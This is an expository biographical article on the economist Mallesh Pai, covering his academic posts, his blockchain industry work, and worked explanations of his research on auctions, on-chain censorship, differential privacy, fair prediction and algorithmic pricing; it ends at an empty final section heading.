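# Mallesh Pai: an economist's work on auctions, privacy and pricing algorithms

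## Education, appointments and field of work

Mallesh Pai is an economic theorist at Rice University in Houston who designs and analyses rules for auctions and other markets. Readers outside economic theory know him mainly for a 2021 paper with two marketing scholars, Karsten Hansen and Kanishka Misra, about sellers that use learning algorithms to set prices. The paper showed that algorithms can settle on high prices even when they ignore one another. The result drew attention because price-fixing law generally requires an agreement between sellers, and these algorithms never make one.

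Pai's main field is mechanism design, the study of how to set the rules of a market or game so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. Pai's personal web page also lists work on the economics of privacy, social learning (how people form beliefs by watching one another) and statistical decision theory (how to make good decisions from limited data). Much of Pai's recent work concerns blockchains, transaction records that many computers keep jointly without a central operator.

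### Degrees and university posts

Pai earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, and then a doctorate in Managerial Economics and Strategy at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. Pai completed the doctorate in 2010 with the dissertation *Essays in Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design*, according to Pai's entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of doctorates and their supervisors. Pai's adviser was the economic theorist Rakesh Vohra, who also worked with Pai as a co-author on auctions for bidders with limited budgets.

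Computer science is closer to this part of economics than it may look. *Foundations of mechanism design* (Garg, Narahari and Gujar, 2008), a tutorial for engineers published two years before Pai finished, described mechanism design as a tool of microeconomics already widely used in computer science, electronic commerce and network economics. Pai has since worked in both fields.

Pai's first academic post was an assistant professorship in economics at the University of Pennsylvania. In April 2025 he counted fifteen years as a professor, so he started in about 2010. Penn Arts & Sciences' announcement of that year's appointments, *SAS Welcomes New Faculty Members*, listed his specialities as mechanism design, auction theory and statistical decision theory; he took up privacy and blockchains later. He held a named chair as Janice and Julian Bers Assistant Professor of the Social Sciences. According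 to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, the Bers family set up these chairs in 1972 for assistant professors of outstanding promise in teaching and scholarship. Pai supervised at least one doctorate at Penn, Rudy Henkel's in 2015. Aaron Roth, the computer scientist with whom he wrote on privacy, is also at Penn.

Pai moved from Penn to Rice, where he was an associate professor when he won the 2020 best-paper award of *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*. Rice University's *Rice economist wins award for best paper from American Economic Association* announced the award. Pai wrote the winning paper, on how auctions with the same rules for everyone can still discriminate, with Rahul Deb, an economist then at the University of Toronto. By February 2023 Pai held an endowed post as Lay Family Associate Professor, according to Rice University's *People, papers and presentations for Feb.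 20, 2023* (2023), which also reported that he shared the RAPSIG Best Pricing Paper Award with Hansen and Misra for their 2021 paper on algorithms. He has since become a full professor, with the title Lay Family Professor, and is a Research Fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a European network of economists.

### Work for blockchain companies

Since 2023 Pai has combined the professorship with work in the cryptocurrency industry. In *Joining Paradigm as Research Advisor* (2025), Pai dates this interest to 2020, when decentralized finance (DeFi), trading and lending services that run as programs on blockchains, was growing quickly. Before taking any job in the industry, Pai wrote a paper with Elijah Fox and Max Resnick, a blockchain researcher, about auctions that run on a blockchain.

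In April 2023 Pai started working with Special Mechanisms Group, a company that the blockchain software firm Consensys bought later that year. Much of the work there concerned maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever decides which transactions enter a blockchain and in what order. Pai also worked on order flow strategy, or where users' transactions go before they reach the chain.

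Pai became a part-time research adviser to Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, in April 2025, while keeping his post at Consensys. He planned to study how the timing of actions affects incentives in blockchain protocols, and what concentrates control of them. He also expected to advise companies in which Paradigm invests. He had already done some work for one of them, Succinct, on markets in which computers compete to produce cryptographic proofs.

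As of July 2026, Pai was on leave from Rice and working at Tempo Labs on "Product/ Research", while still advising Paradigm, according to his web page. Tempo builds a blockchain for payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value is typically tied to the US dollar. Paradigm and the payments company Stripe announced the blockchain jointly (Schwartz 2025, *Stripe and Paradigm announce new payments-focused blockchain Tempo*), and it went live in March 2026 (Weiss 2026, *Stripe-backed crypto startup Tempo releases AI payments protocol, launches blockchain*).

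Pai now studies rules for systems that his employers build or invest in, which gives him close knowledge of how they work and also a stake in their success. His theorems can be judged by their proofs regardless of who pays him, but there is more reason for caution about his choice of problems and about the case he made, on joining Paradigm, for blockchains as future infrastructure.

### Mechanism design and the second-price auction

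Mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will bring it about, whereas most of game theory takes the rules as given and works out how people will behave under them. Designing the rules is difficult because the person who sets them usually lacks information that the participants have and may gain by hiding.

Suppose a seller has one item and two possible buyers, Ana and Ben. The item is worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben, but each knows only their own figure and the seller knows neither. The seller wants the item to go to the person who values it most. If the seller just asks them what it's worth and charges nothing, both will name a huge number. Charging the winner their own bid stops the exaggeration, but it gives buyers a reason to bid too low. If Ana bids 10 and wins, she pays exactly what the item is worth to her and gains nothing, so she will bid less. How much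 less depends on her guess about Ben.

A second-price auction solves this. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid honestly, Ana wins with 10 and pays Ben's 7, so she gains 3. Ben gains and pays nothing.

Neither can do better with a false bid. Ana still wins and pays 7 with any other bid above 7, because her own bid doesn't affect the price. If she bids below 7, she loses the item and her gain of 3. Ben loses with any bid below 10. He can win by bidding more than 10, but he then pays Ana's bid of 10 for something worth 7 to him, a loss of 3.

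The same argument works for any numbers. Suppose a bidder's value is *v* and the highest bid among the others is *p*. Winning brings a gain of *v* − *p* and losing brings 0, so the bidder wants to win when *p* is below *v* and to lose when *p* is above it. A bid of *v* achieves this for every *p*, so the bidder does not need to know or guess anything about the rivals.

Economists call rules incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting private information truthfully. The second-price auction has a strong form of this property, since truthful reporting is best whatever the others do. Many other sets of rules have only a weaker form, in which truthful reporting is best on average if the others are truthful too.

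Honest bidding by both is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing only their own. This is a less demanding requirement, and the same auction has other equilibria that a seller would not want. Suppose Ben bids 12 and Ana bids 0. Ben wins, pays 0 and gains 7, so he has no reason to change. Ana could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to her. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the item goes to the person who values it less and the seller earns nothing. Theorists put more trust in the honest equilibrium because this one requires Ben to risk a bid well above his value and Ana to give up a bid that could never hurt her.

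Nash equilibrium applies to sellers as well as bidders. When several sellers each set a price once, their prices are in equilibrium if no seller would earn more by changing only their own price. Pai, Hansen and Misra used these equilibrium prices as their benchmark for judging whether the prices that algorithms reach are high.

### Why theorists concentrate on truthful rules

Real markets often run on rules under which nobody reports a value honestly, and the auction in which the winner pays their own bid is the standard case. Suppose Ana thinks Ben's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and expects him to bid half of it. His bid is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability *b*/10. Ana's expected gain is

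(10 − *b*) × *b*/10,

which is largest at *b* = 5, where it comes to 2.5. Half her value is therefore her best bid. If Ben has the same beliefs about Ana, the same calculation gives him a bid of 3.5. Bidding half is a Nash equilibrium, and in it Ana wins and pays 5.

The seller could do the halving instead. The bidders report their values, the highest report wins, and the winner pays half of what they reported. Ana wanted to bid 5, and she now gets the same result by reporting 10, her true value. The winner and the price are the same as before, but the rules are now incentive compatible in the weaker sense, because honesty is best for Ana only given her beliefs about Ben.

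The same trick works for any set of rules and any equilibrium under them. Building the participants' strategies into the rules produces a truthful procedure with the same outcome. Theorists call this the revelation principle, and it makes the designer's problem manageable. Someone who wants the auction with the highest revenue, for example, cannot examine every conceivable auction, but can search only the truthful ones, because every other auction has a truthful equivalent that raises the same revenue.

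Averaged over all pairs of values between 0 and 20, the two auctions earn the seller the same amount, about 6.67. The second-price auction earns more in this example, 7 rather than 5, but with values of 10 and 2 it would earn only 2, while the other would still earn 5.

In all of this, a single number describes what each bidder knows. "Multi-dimensional" in the title of Pai's dissertation refers to problems that require more than one number. For instance, a buyer may value several goods differently, or have a spending limit as well as a value. Even the second-price auction can fail in such cases. If Ana values the item at 10 but has only 5 to spend, and the next-highest bid is 7, an honest bid of 10 commits her to a price she cannot pay.

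## Auction rules: budgets, discrimination and blockchains

Pai has co-written three papers, each on how a common assumption about auctions can fail. Auction theory usually assumes that buyers can pay whatever an item is worth to them and that every bid reaches the seller. Lawmakers often assume that an auction is fair if its rules ignore who is bidding.

### Buyers with limited budgets

In *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders*, Pai and Vohra (2011) looked for the auction that earns the seller the most when buyers can't pay more than their budgets. For example, a buyer might value an item at 10 but have only 5 to spend. In their model, several buyers want one item. Each buyer knows their own value and budget, while the seller knows only how likely each combination is.

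Pai and Vohra use a small example to show that a seller earns less than it could by treating each buyer's value as the smaller of their value and budget, then running the usual revenue-maximising auction. Under this shortcut, Ana counts as a buyer with a value of 5. In the example, two buyers each have a publicly known budget of 1, and their values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. With the shortcut, all buyers with values above 1 look the same, and the seller can do no better than charge 1. There is a 3/4 chance that at least one buyer will pay that, so the seller earns 0.75 on average.

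The shortcut treats a buyer who values the item at 1.1 the same as one who values it at 1.9. Both have only 1 to spend, but the second will pay more for a better chance of winning. The seller can use this difference in an all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid whether they win or lose. Pai and Vohra's formulas give a minimum bid of about 0.45 for this example. Buyers with values below about 0.95 stay out, and those with values up to about 1.55 bid between 0.45 and 0.83. Everyone above that bids the full 1, and a random draw breaks ties. The seller earns about 0.82.

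Laffont and Robert had largely solved this case, in which all buyers have the same known budget. Pai and Vohra's main result is about budgets that differ and are private. Suppose each buyer is equally likely to have a low budget *L* or a high one. Poorer buyers with high values all bid *L*, the most they can, so in an ordinary all-pay auction a richer buyer could beat them by bidding slightly more. In the best auction, the seller treats every bid between *L* and some higher threshold as if it were *L*. If nobody bids above the threshold, a random draw among these bids decides the winner. Richer buyers with only moderately high values enter the draw, while those with the highest values pay well above *L* to avoid it.

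This helps poorer buyers by improving their chances of winning. Pai and Vohra proved that a seller already using the best auction cannot raise revenue by giving these buyers lump-sum subsidies so that they put more pressure on richer rivals. They noted that earlier arguments that subsidies pay for themselves had assumed particular auction formats that were not the best available.

The usual proof technique in this field relies on calculus, which breaks down here. A buyer can imitate another only if they can afford what the other would pay, so some ways of cheating become impossible abruptly as payments rise. Pai and Vohra therefore allowed only a finite number of values and budgets, which made the seller's task a linear program: maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. They also described each auction only by the chance of winning that it gives each kind of buyer. An earlier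 theorem, by Border, identifies which chances are possible. Take any group of buyer types, and suppose that each of *N* buyers belongs to it with probability *q* and that members win with average probability *a*. Then

*N* × *q* × *a* ≤ 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

The left side is the chance that a member of the group wins, which cannot exceed the chance that at least one member is present. For the group of buyers with values above 1 in the example, *N* = 2 and *q* = 1/2, so *a* can be at most 3/4.

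The published version, *Optimal auctions with financially constrained buyers* (2014), has the same main results. They depend on a buyer's budget being unrelated to how much they value the item, an assumption that Pai and Vohra found hard to relax. It may not hold when firms buy licences, for example, because the richest firms may also get the most value from a licence.

### Equal rules that discriminate

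In Pai and Vohra's model, buyers are alike until they learn their values and budgets. In *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* (2017), Deb and Pai studied buyers from groups whose values tend to differ. States such as California and Michigan ban favouritism by race, sex or ethnicity in government purchasing, and the main practical response has been to make auctions anonymous. Deb and Pai asked how much anonymity restricts a seller who wants to favour one group.

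They called an auction symmetric if each buyer submits a single number, the highest number above some minimum wins, and payments depend on the bids but never on who made them. They proved that a seller can produce almost any discriminatory outcome with such an auction. The proof uses the fact that a buyer's payment can depend on the other bids, and that buyers from different groups face different competitors.

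In their main example, buyer 1's value is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 4, and buyer 2's anything from 1 to 2. A second-price auction always sells to buyer 1 and earns 2 with the best minimum price. The seller can do better by sometimes letting buyer 2 win, which forces buyer 1 to compete. The auction with the highest revenue subtracts 2 from buyer 1's value and 1 from buyer 2's, and sells to the buyer with the higher result. Buyer 2 wins a quarter of the time despite never valuing the item more, and the seller earns about 2.17 on average.

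An open handicap like this would break a ban on favouritism, but Deb and Pai found a symmetric auction with the same result. The highest bid wins. Whether they win or lose, a buyer who bids *b*, up to 2, pays 5*b*/2 + *b*²/4 if the other bid is below 1 and receives *b*/2 if it is 1 or more. A buyer who bids above 2 pays 2.5. In equilibrium, buyer 1 bids twice the amount by which their value exceeds 2, and buyer 2 bids twice the amount by which theirs exceeds 1. Buyer 1's bids are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 4, and buyer 2's from 0 to 2.

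A bid of 2 costs 6 if the other bid is below 1 and otherwise brings in 1. The two buyers can expect to pay very different amounts for it:

| Who bids 2 | Chance that the other bid is below 1 | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 6 − 1/2 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Buyer 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 × 6 − 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 |

In effect, each buyer has to bet on the other's bid, and the odds are better for buyer 2.

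Deb and Pai extended this construction to any number of buyers. It can fail only if two buyers' bids would follow exactly the same pattern but the seller wants them to pay different amounts. Suppose one buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the other's anything from 1 to 2. A symmetric auction can reproduce a subsidy of 0.99 for the weaker buyer, but not a subsidy of exactly 1, because the two buyers' bids would then follow the same pattern.

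The example also shows why such an auction would be hard to run. Buyer 2 sometimes pays 6 for something worth 2, and a real bidder might refuse or be unable to pay. Buyers also cannot work out what to bid unless they know how their competitors' values are distributed. Deb and Pai acknowledged both problems. They proved that anonymity alone cannot guarantee a fair outcome, but did not show that sellers actually discriminate in this way.

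As a remedy, they proposed adding simple conditions that a regulator could check. One condition, that losers neither pay nor receive anything, rules out the revenue-maximising outcome in the example. Two buyers who win with the same bid, of 2 or less, would then pay the same price on average, because the losing bid is equally likely to be anything below theirs in both cases. Buyer 1 wins twice as often as buyer 2 with such a bid, so buyer 1's expected payment would have to be twice as large, but the seller needs 2.5 from one and 0.75 from the other. In most other cases, the seller can still discriminate without charging or paying losers, so Deb and Pai considered further conditions, such as barring payments to winners or requiring that higher bids never cost less.

 

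In Rice University's announcement of the paper's 2020 American Economic Association award, Pai compared these auctions to machine learning algorithms that seem neutral but can also discriminate when they inform decisions about credit and employment.

### Bids that never arrive

Pai recalls turning to blockchains in 2020 because ideas he had taught, such as auctions and equilibria, were now running as code. He started by asking why auctions work less well on blockchains than in traditional markets.

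Fox, Pai and Resnick (2023), in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions*, trace much of the risk of censorship in these auctions to how blockchains collect bids. Each bid is a transaction, and a single computer, the proposer, decides which transactions go into each block. On Ethereum, a new block is due every 12 seconds. Bidders attach a tip, which the proposer receives only if it includes their bid. Because the proposer briefly has a monopoly over which bids are included, a dishonest bidder can pay it to leave out a competitor's bid.

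Suppose there are two bidders in a second-price auction, with values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The honest bidder submits a sealed bid with a public tip *t*. The dishonest bidder sees the tip and can bribe the proposer with the same amount to drop the bid, then win the item for nothing. This is worthwhile whenever the item is worth at least *t* to the dishonest bidder, so the honest bid gets through with probability *t*. The honest bidder, whose value is *v*, then wins and pays only the tip, for an expected gain of

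*t* × (*v* − *t*),

which is largest at *t* = *v*/2. An honest bidder with a value of 0.8 tips 0.4 and loses to anyone dishonest with a value above 0.4. Overall the dishonest bidder wins 3/4 of the time. The seller earns nothing, compared with 1/3 in an ordinary second-price auction, and the proposer collects 1/4 on average. Sealing the bids does not help, because anyone can double the tip to find the honest bidder's value.

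The dishonest bidder wins more often when there are more honest bidders. Its best strategy is to buy out all of them at once, so each honest bidder's tip helps protect every honest bid. But only one honest bidder can win, so each leaves the tipping to the others. By the paper's formulas, the dishonest bidder wins about 88% of the time against two honest bidders and 98% against ten.

One solution is to keep the auction open for several blocks with different proposers. Excluding a bid for *k* blocks costs *k* × *t*, because each proposer must be bribed. But the number of blocks must grow faster than the number of bidders, which makes the auction too slow for many financial uses.

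Fox and his co-authors preferred to have several proposers at once and to count any bid that at least one of them includes. Bidders offer a large tip *T* to a proposer who is alone in including their bid, and a small tip *t* to each if several do. Someone who wants to keep a bid out must offer every proposer a bribe of *T*, because any proposer could earn *T* by being the only one to refuse. With *k* proposers, the bribes cost *k* × *T*, while the bidder pays at most *k* × *t* when several proposers include the bid.

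With two proposers and *T* = 1, excluding a bid costs 2, more than the item could be worth to anyone. Smaller bribes don't save money. If the briber offers each proposer 0.5 and *t* is 0, each accepts half the time, so the bid is excluded a quarter of the time at an average cost of 0.5, or 2 per successful exclusion. The dishonest bidder therefore does better to compete honestly, and the auction works as intended. All honest bidders can offer the same tips, so the tips no longer reveal their values.

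### Objections to multiple proposers

The model has no limit on block space, so every proposer can include every bid. In *Price of Censorship*, Saraf, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2026) added a limit, so each duplicate displaces another transaction. They also accounted for Ethereum's practice of destroying most of each fee, which leaves the proposer with only a small tip for a briber to match. They calculated that, at fee levels from early 2026, censoring a transaction costs about 9% of what its sender pays if there is one proposer, and about 2.5 times what the sender pays if there are 49. Duplication reduces the number of different transactions in a block, but most of this loss comes with the first few extra proposers.

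Saraf and colleagues got their best results from an extreme version of the two-tip scheme, in which proposers earn nothing for duplicates. But under this version, a user who cooperates with one proposer can arrange a duplicate and avoid the tip. The small tip in the original scheme makes this less attractive.

Multiple proposers also create new ways to profit from other people's transactions. Landers and Marsh (2025), in *MEV in Multiple Concurrent Proposer Blockchains*, described how a bidder with access to a faster proposer can wait for a competitor's bid to become public and still bid in the same round. Fox and his co-authors assumed that bids would be encrypted, but encryption would hide only the amount, not the fact that someone had bid.

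Resnick has since helped design a system of this kind for Solana, another large blockchain. *Solana Constellation* (Watt and Resnick, 2026) outlines a design in which several proposers submit transactions every 50 milliseconds and other computers, called attesters, record what they receive. A leader still assembles the block but must include any transaction that enough attesters recorded. The network enforces this rule, which replaces the incentive from conditional tips.

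The infrastructure company Helius raised several objections in *Constellation*. A proposer can send transactions slightly late, so that a competitor's bid misses the cutoff, and nobody can distinguish this from an ordinary network delay. Users can protect themselves by sending a transaction through several proposers, but this reveals it to more parties, and they must pay each one a separate inclusion fee.

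## Privacy, prediction and the route to learning algorithms

In an auction, a slightly higher bid can change who wins and what they pay. Pai and the computer scientist Aaron Roth have instead studied rules under which no single person's report has much effect on the outcome. They took the idea from research on how to publish statistics without exposing the people in the data.

### Differential privacy

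Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a small factor. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2006. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, give the standard definition. Take any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's data. A procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

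Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so an output with a 20% probability under one data set has a probability between 18.1% and 22.1% under the other.

A procedure that uses the data needs some randomness to meet this standard. A hospital that wants to publish how many patients have a disease, for instance, can add to the count a random number *x* drawn with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). One patient changes the true count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the published figure is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 12 useless.

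The guarantee extends to whatever anyone later does with the output. In Ghosh and Roth's example, including a person's data in the calculation cannot raise that person's chance of being denied health insurance by more than the same factor.

### From privacy to honest reports

In 2007 Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar noticed that differential privacy also limits what people can gain by lying. Let *T* be a person's expected payoff from a truthful report and *F* the expected payoff from a false one, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. An expected payoff is an average weighted by probabilities, and the lie raises each probability by a factor of at most e^ε. So *F* is at most e^ε × *T*, and

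*F* − *T* ≤ (e^ε − 1) × *T* ≤ e^ε − 1.

At ε = 0.1, a person can gain at most about 0.105 by lying, roughly a tenth of the gap between the worst and best possible payoffs. At ε = 1, the limit is 1.72, which has no effect because nobody can gain more than 1.

*Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth 2018), a survey first published in 2013, distinguishes two uses of differential privacy in economics. Economists can use it to make rules stable even where nobody cares about privacy, and to measure what people lose when they do care.

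Stable rules also offer some protection against collusion. If three people coordinate their lies, the factor becomes e^(3ε), so at ε = 0.1 each can gain at most 0.35. A second-price auction lacks this protection. In the earlier example, Ana would save 7 by persuading Ben to bid nothing.

Pai and Roth illustrate the method with a seller of software, which costs nothing to copy. Buyers report values between 0 and 1, and the seller calculates how much revenue each possible price would bring. The seller then draws the price at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(ε × revenue/2). One buyer's report can change the revenue at any price by at most 1, so it has little influence on the draw.

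Suppose ε is 0.1 and there are two possible prices: 0.5, at which 600 people would buy, and 0.8, at which 300 would. The revenues are 300 and 240, so the seller picks the higher price with probability 4.74%. If a buyer who values the good at 0.9 reports 0.6 instead, the probability of the higher price falls to 4.57%, and the buyer gains about 0.0005 on average.

A buyer gains very little by lying here, but loses nothing either. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz raised the general objection that if no report has much effect, every report is nearly optimal, including false ones. In the software example, Pai and Roth answer this by holding buyers to their reports. A buyer who reported 0.6 then cannot buy at a price of 0.8, and ends up about 0.004 worse off on average than an honest buyer.

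### Privacy as something people value

When people do care about privacy, an economist has to ask what it is worth to them, and Pai and Roth found that existing models produced surprising results. In a model by Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman, a seller can use customers' past purchases to set higher prices for them. If customers can hide those purchases for free, they all do, which leaves them worse off and the seller better off.

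A researcher who buys medical information by offering everyone the same payment will hear mainly from people who care little about privacy, who may not be typical. Asking people to name their own price could fix this, but the price itself may reveal private information, for example if someone asks for much more after seeing a cancer specialist. Ghosh and Roth proved that, if there is no upper limit on how much people may value privacy, no auction of this type can compensate everyone for what their price reveals and still produce a useful estimate.

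Pai and Roth describe Fleischer and Lyu's way around this problem. The researcher offers one payment to people who have the disease and another to people who don't, chosen so that both groups are equally likely to accept. Accepting then reveals nothing about a person's health. However, the researcher must be able to verify who has the disease and know in advance how each group values privacy.

### Advice for large populations

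*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) uses privacy to coordinate people who do not know one another's preferences. In their survey, Pai and Roth illustrate the problem with the example of a city where most drivers use the same navigation service. Each morning, drivers enter their destinations and the service suggests routes. The service is a mediator, meaning that it collects reports and recommends actions but cannot charge anyone or make anyone follow its advice.

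The mediator could work out an equilibrium from the reports and tell each driver their part in it. Kearns and colleagues used correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator draws everyone's recommendations jointly at random, and each person, seeing only their own, does best by following it. But a single report can change which equilibrium the mediator picks.

They give an example in which people choose between the beach and the mountains and like to have company. Mountain lovers get 10 if everyone goes to the mountains and 5 if everyone goes to the beach. Beach lovers get the reverse. Either outcome is an equilibrium, because anyone who went to the other place alone would get nothing. A mediator could send everyone to the beach if fewer than half of the reports come from beach lovers, and to the mountains otherwise. With 500 beach lovers and 501 mountain lovers, everyone goes to the beach.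 But if one mountain lover withholds their report, everyone goes to the mountains, and the mountain lover who withheld it gets 10 instead of 5.

The solution is to limit how much one person's report affects the advice others receive. Ordinary differential privacy is too strict, because a driver's own route has to depend on their destination. Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed joint differential privacy, which requires that, for each person, the recommendations to everyone else, taken together, barely depend on that person's report. Even if all the other drivers compared their routes, they would learn little about where the remaining driver was going.

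Following the advice is then nearly optimal. Let α be the most that anyone can gain by reporting as usual but departing from the recommendation, again with payoffs between 0 and 1. A driver who reports but takes some other route gains at most α. Withholding the report as well changes only the advice to other drivers, and joint differential privacy limits the further gain to ε + δ, where δ is a small extra change in probability that the definition allows. The total gain is therefore at most

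α + ε + δ.

To find recommendations, the mediator simulates many rounds of play. In each round, each driver's learning algorithm shifts towards the routes that have done well so far, and the average of this simulated play approaches a correlated equilibrium. The mediator hides individual reports by adding noise to the payoffs the algorithms learn from. In a large population it needs little noise, because one driver's choice of route hardly affects anyone else.

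Stronger privacy still requires more noise and so a less exact equilibrium. If one person among *n* can change another's payoff by at most about 1/*n*, and the number of possible actions is fixed, α is roughly proportional to 1/(ε√*n*). Ignoring δ and constants, the possible gain is

ε + 1/(ε√*n*),

which is smallest when ε = *n*^(−1/4). The gain therefore shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many people. For 10,000 people *n*^(−1/4) is 0.1, and for 16 people it is 0.5. The full formula also has constants and logarithmic terms, so the guarantee means little in small groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that other private algorithms cannot do much better on α: at a fixed level of privacy, it can't shrink faster than about 1/√(*n* log *n*).

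The 2013 result assumes that people can stay out but cannot lie, as when a navigation device detects a driver's location itself. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) allowed for lying in congestion games, in which people's costs depend on how many others use the same roads or other facilities. In these games the mediator has to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, because correlated recommendations can reward lying. In one example, the mediator tosses a coin to recommend either the beach or the mountains to one person, and recommends the other place to anyone who claims to be antisocial. A sociable person can raise their expected payoff from 1 to 1.25 by claiming to be antisocial and then doing the opposite of what the mediator recommends.

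The mediator guarantees an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. This is acceptable in many traffic models, because every equilibrium achieves a sizeable share of the best possible total payoff. But other researchers have shown that no practical algorithm can guarantee even a small share for games in general.

### Predictions that change behaviour

Pai's later work with Roth turned to prediction. One paper concerns a dispute over COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending and informs criminal sentencing in the United States. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders much more often than white defendants. The algorithm's developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Researchers then proved that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can meet both standards of fairness.

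In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020), Pai and co-authors including Jung, Kannan, Roth and Vohra asked which fairness standard is compatible with minimising crime. Earlier studies had mostly treated crime rates as fixed, but in this model people consider the court's rule when deciding whether to commit a crime. A person gains ρ from committing a crime or ω from staying innocent, and loses κ if convicted. These amounts vary from person to person, and their distribution can differ between groups. The court sees evidence of varying strength, and the distribution of that strength depends only on whether the person committed the crime.

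If the court convicts guilty people with probability *c* and innocent people with probability *i*, a person commits the crime when

ρ − ω > κ × (*c* − *i*).

The court can influence only *c* − *i*, the amount by which committing the crime raises the chance of conviction. The rule that makes this difference largest is the same for every group, because the evidence works the same way for everyone. A court that wants to minimise crime should therefore require equally strong evidence against everyone, which makes its error rates equal across groups, the standard ProPublica favoured.

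The main alternative is to convict everyone whose probability of guilt exceeds the same threshold. The same evidence implies a higher probability of guilt in a group with more crime, so the court convicts that group's members on weaker evidence. For example, let the strength of evidence *s* run from 0 to 1, with density 2*s* for guilty people and 2(1 − *s*) for innocent people. Suppose the court convicts when guilt is more likely than not, and that 20% of one group and 40% of another commit crimes under this rule.

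| Rule | Evidence required | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt more likely than not, 20% group | 0.8 | 36% | 4% | 32 points |
| Guilt more likely than not, 40% group | 0.6 | 64% | 16% | 48 points |
| Same evidence for everyone | 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

Under the first rule, innocent members of the 40% group are four times as likely to be convicted as innocent members of the 20% group. People in the 20% group have less to lose from crime, because the court gives them the benefit of the doubt whatever they do. Requiring the same evidence to convict anyone deters both groups more.

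It also convicts a quarter of innocent people in this illustration. The court in the model counts crimes but not wrongful convictions, and many people would reject that objective. The result depends on potential offenders responding to conviction rates. If their behaviour were fixed, using the same probability of guilt for everyone would produce more accurate verdicts.

Jung and colleagues extended the result to cases where police search some groups more than others. In these cases, the court should equalise error rates among the people searched. If the evidence is less reliable for one group, the result holds only under further conditions.

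### Competing predictions from the same data

The court in that model knows how its evidence relates to guilt. *Competing Models* (2019), which Pai wrote with Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and a third co-author, studies people who disagree about which facts matter. In its main example, bidders compete in a second-price auction for an asset, such as a firm, that is worth more to an owner who can predict some quantity accurately. They all have the same data, but each uses a different set of variables. Since each bidder does best by bidding what they think the asset is worth to them, the winner is the one who expects to predict most accurately, whether or not that expectation is correct.

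A bidder's expected squared error combines the bidder's estimate of the random noise that no model could predict with uncertainty about the model's coefficients, which describe how much each variable matters. A bidder who leaves out a relevant variable mistakes its effect for noise, which raises the noise estimate. Including more variables increases the uncertainty because there are more coefficients to estimate.

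Small models therefore have an advantage when data are scarce. The paper compares Dr. A, who thinks that only one variable matters, with Dr. B, who correctly uses all 100. After five observations, Dr. A is confident about a single coefficient, while Dr. B has learned little about 100. Dr. A wins the auction with a misspecified model, which leaves out variables that affect the outcome. With more data, Dr. A notices how poorly the model fits, and Dr. B eventually becomes more confident.

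A smaller example with rough numbers shows the reversal. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and a full model has 10 unrelated variables, each also with a variance of 1. In a model with only one of those variables, the noise variance is 1.1. With *n* observations, each coefficient adds about 1/*n* of the noise variance to the expected error. After 50 observations, the expected error is about 1.12 for the small model and 1.20 for the full model. After 500, it is about 1.10 for the small model and 1.02 for the full model.

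Bidders who omit relevant variables never win once there is enough data, but those who include irrelevant ones still can, however much data there is. The results for small samples assume a particular mathematical form for the bidders' initial beliefs. Montiel Olea and colleagues also assumed that all bidders are equally confident before they see any data, so that nobody wins merely by starting out overconfident.

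### The path to pricing algorithms

Pai's papers and their acknowledgements show part of his path to pricing algorithms, but not why he took it. His first degree was in computer science, and he was in contact with Roth by November 2011, when Ghosh and Roth thanked him for comments on their paper. The 2013 mediator already relied on learning algorithms, but they ran inside a simulation, not in a real market.

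Pai's entries in an online bibliography of computer science show a growing interest in prediction after that. They include a 2014 article on overfitting, the mistake of fitting a model to chance patterns in data, and a 2017 paper on fairness incentives. Several papers from 2021 and 2022 cover multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within many overlapping groups, and algorithms that must predict as data arrive.

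*Competing Models*, first drafted in October 2017, has a more direct link to the pricing work. Misspecified models are central to both that paper and *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021), and Pai credits the same US National Science Foundation grant, CCF-1763349, in both.

Hansen and Misra were both at the Rady School of Management at the University of California, San Diego, when the pricing paper appeared. Misra had already worked on pricing with bandit algorithms, which are learning rules that repeatedly choose among options and balance trying them out against using the best one so far. The 2021 paper cites a 2019 study he co-wrote as one of several that assume competitors do not respond to a seller's prices.

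## Pricing algorithms that reach high prices independently

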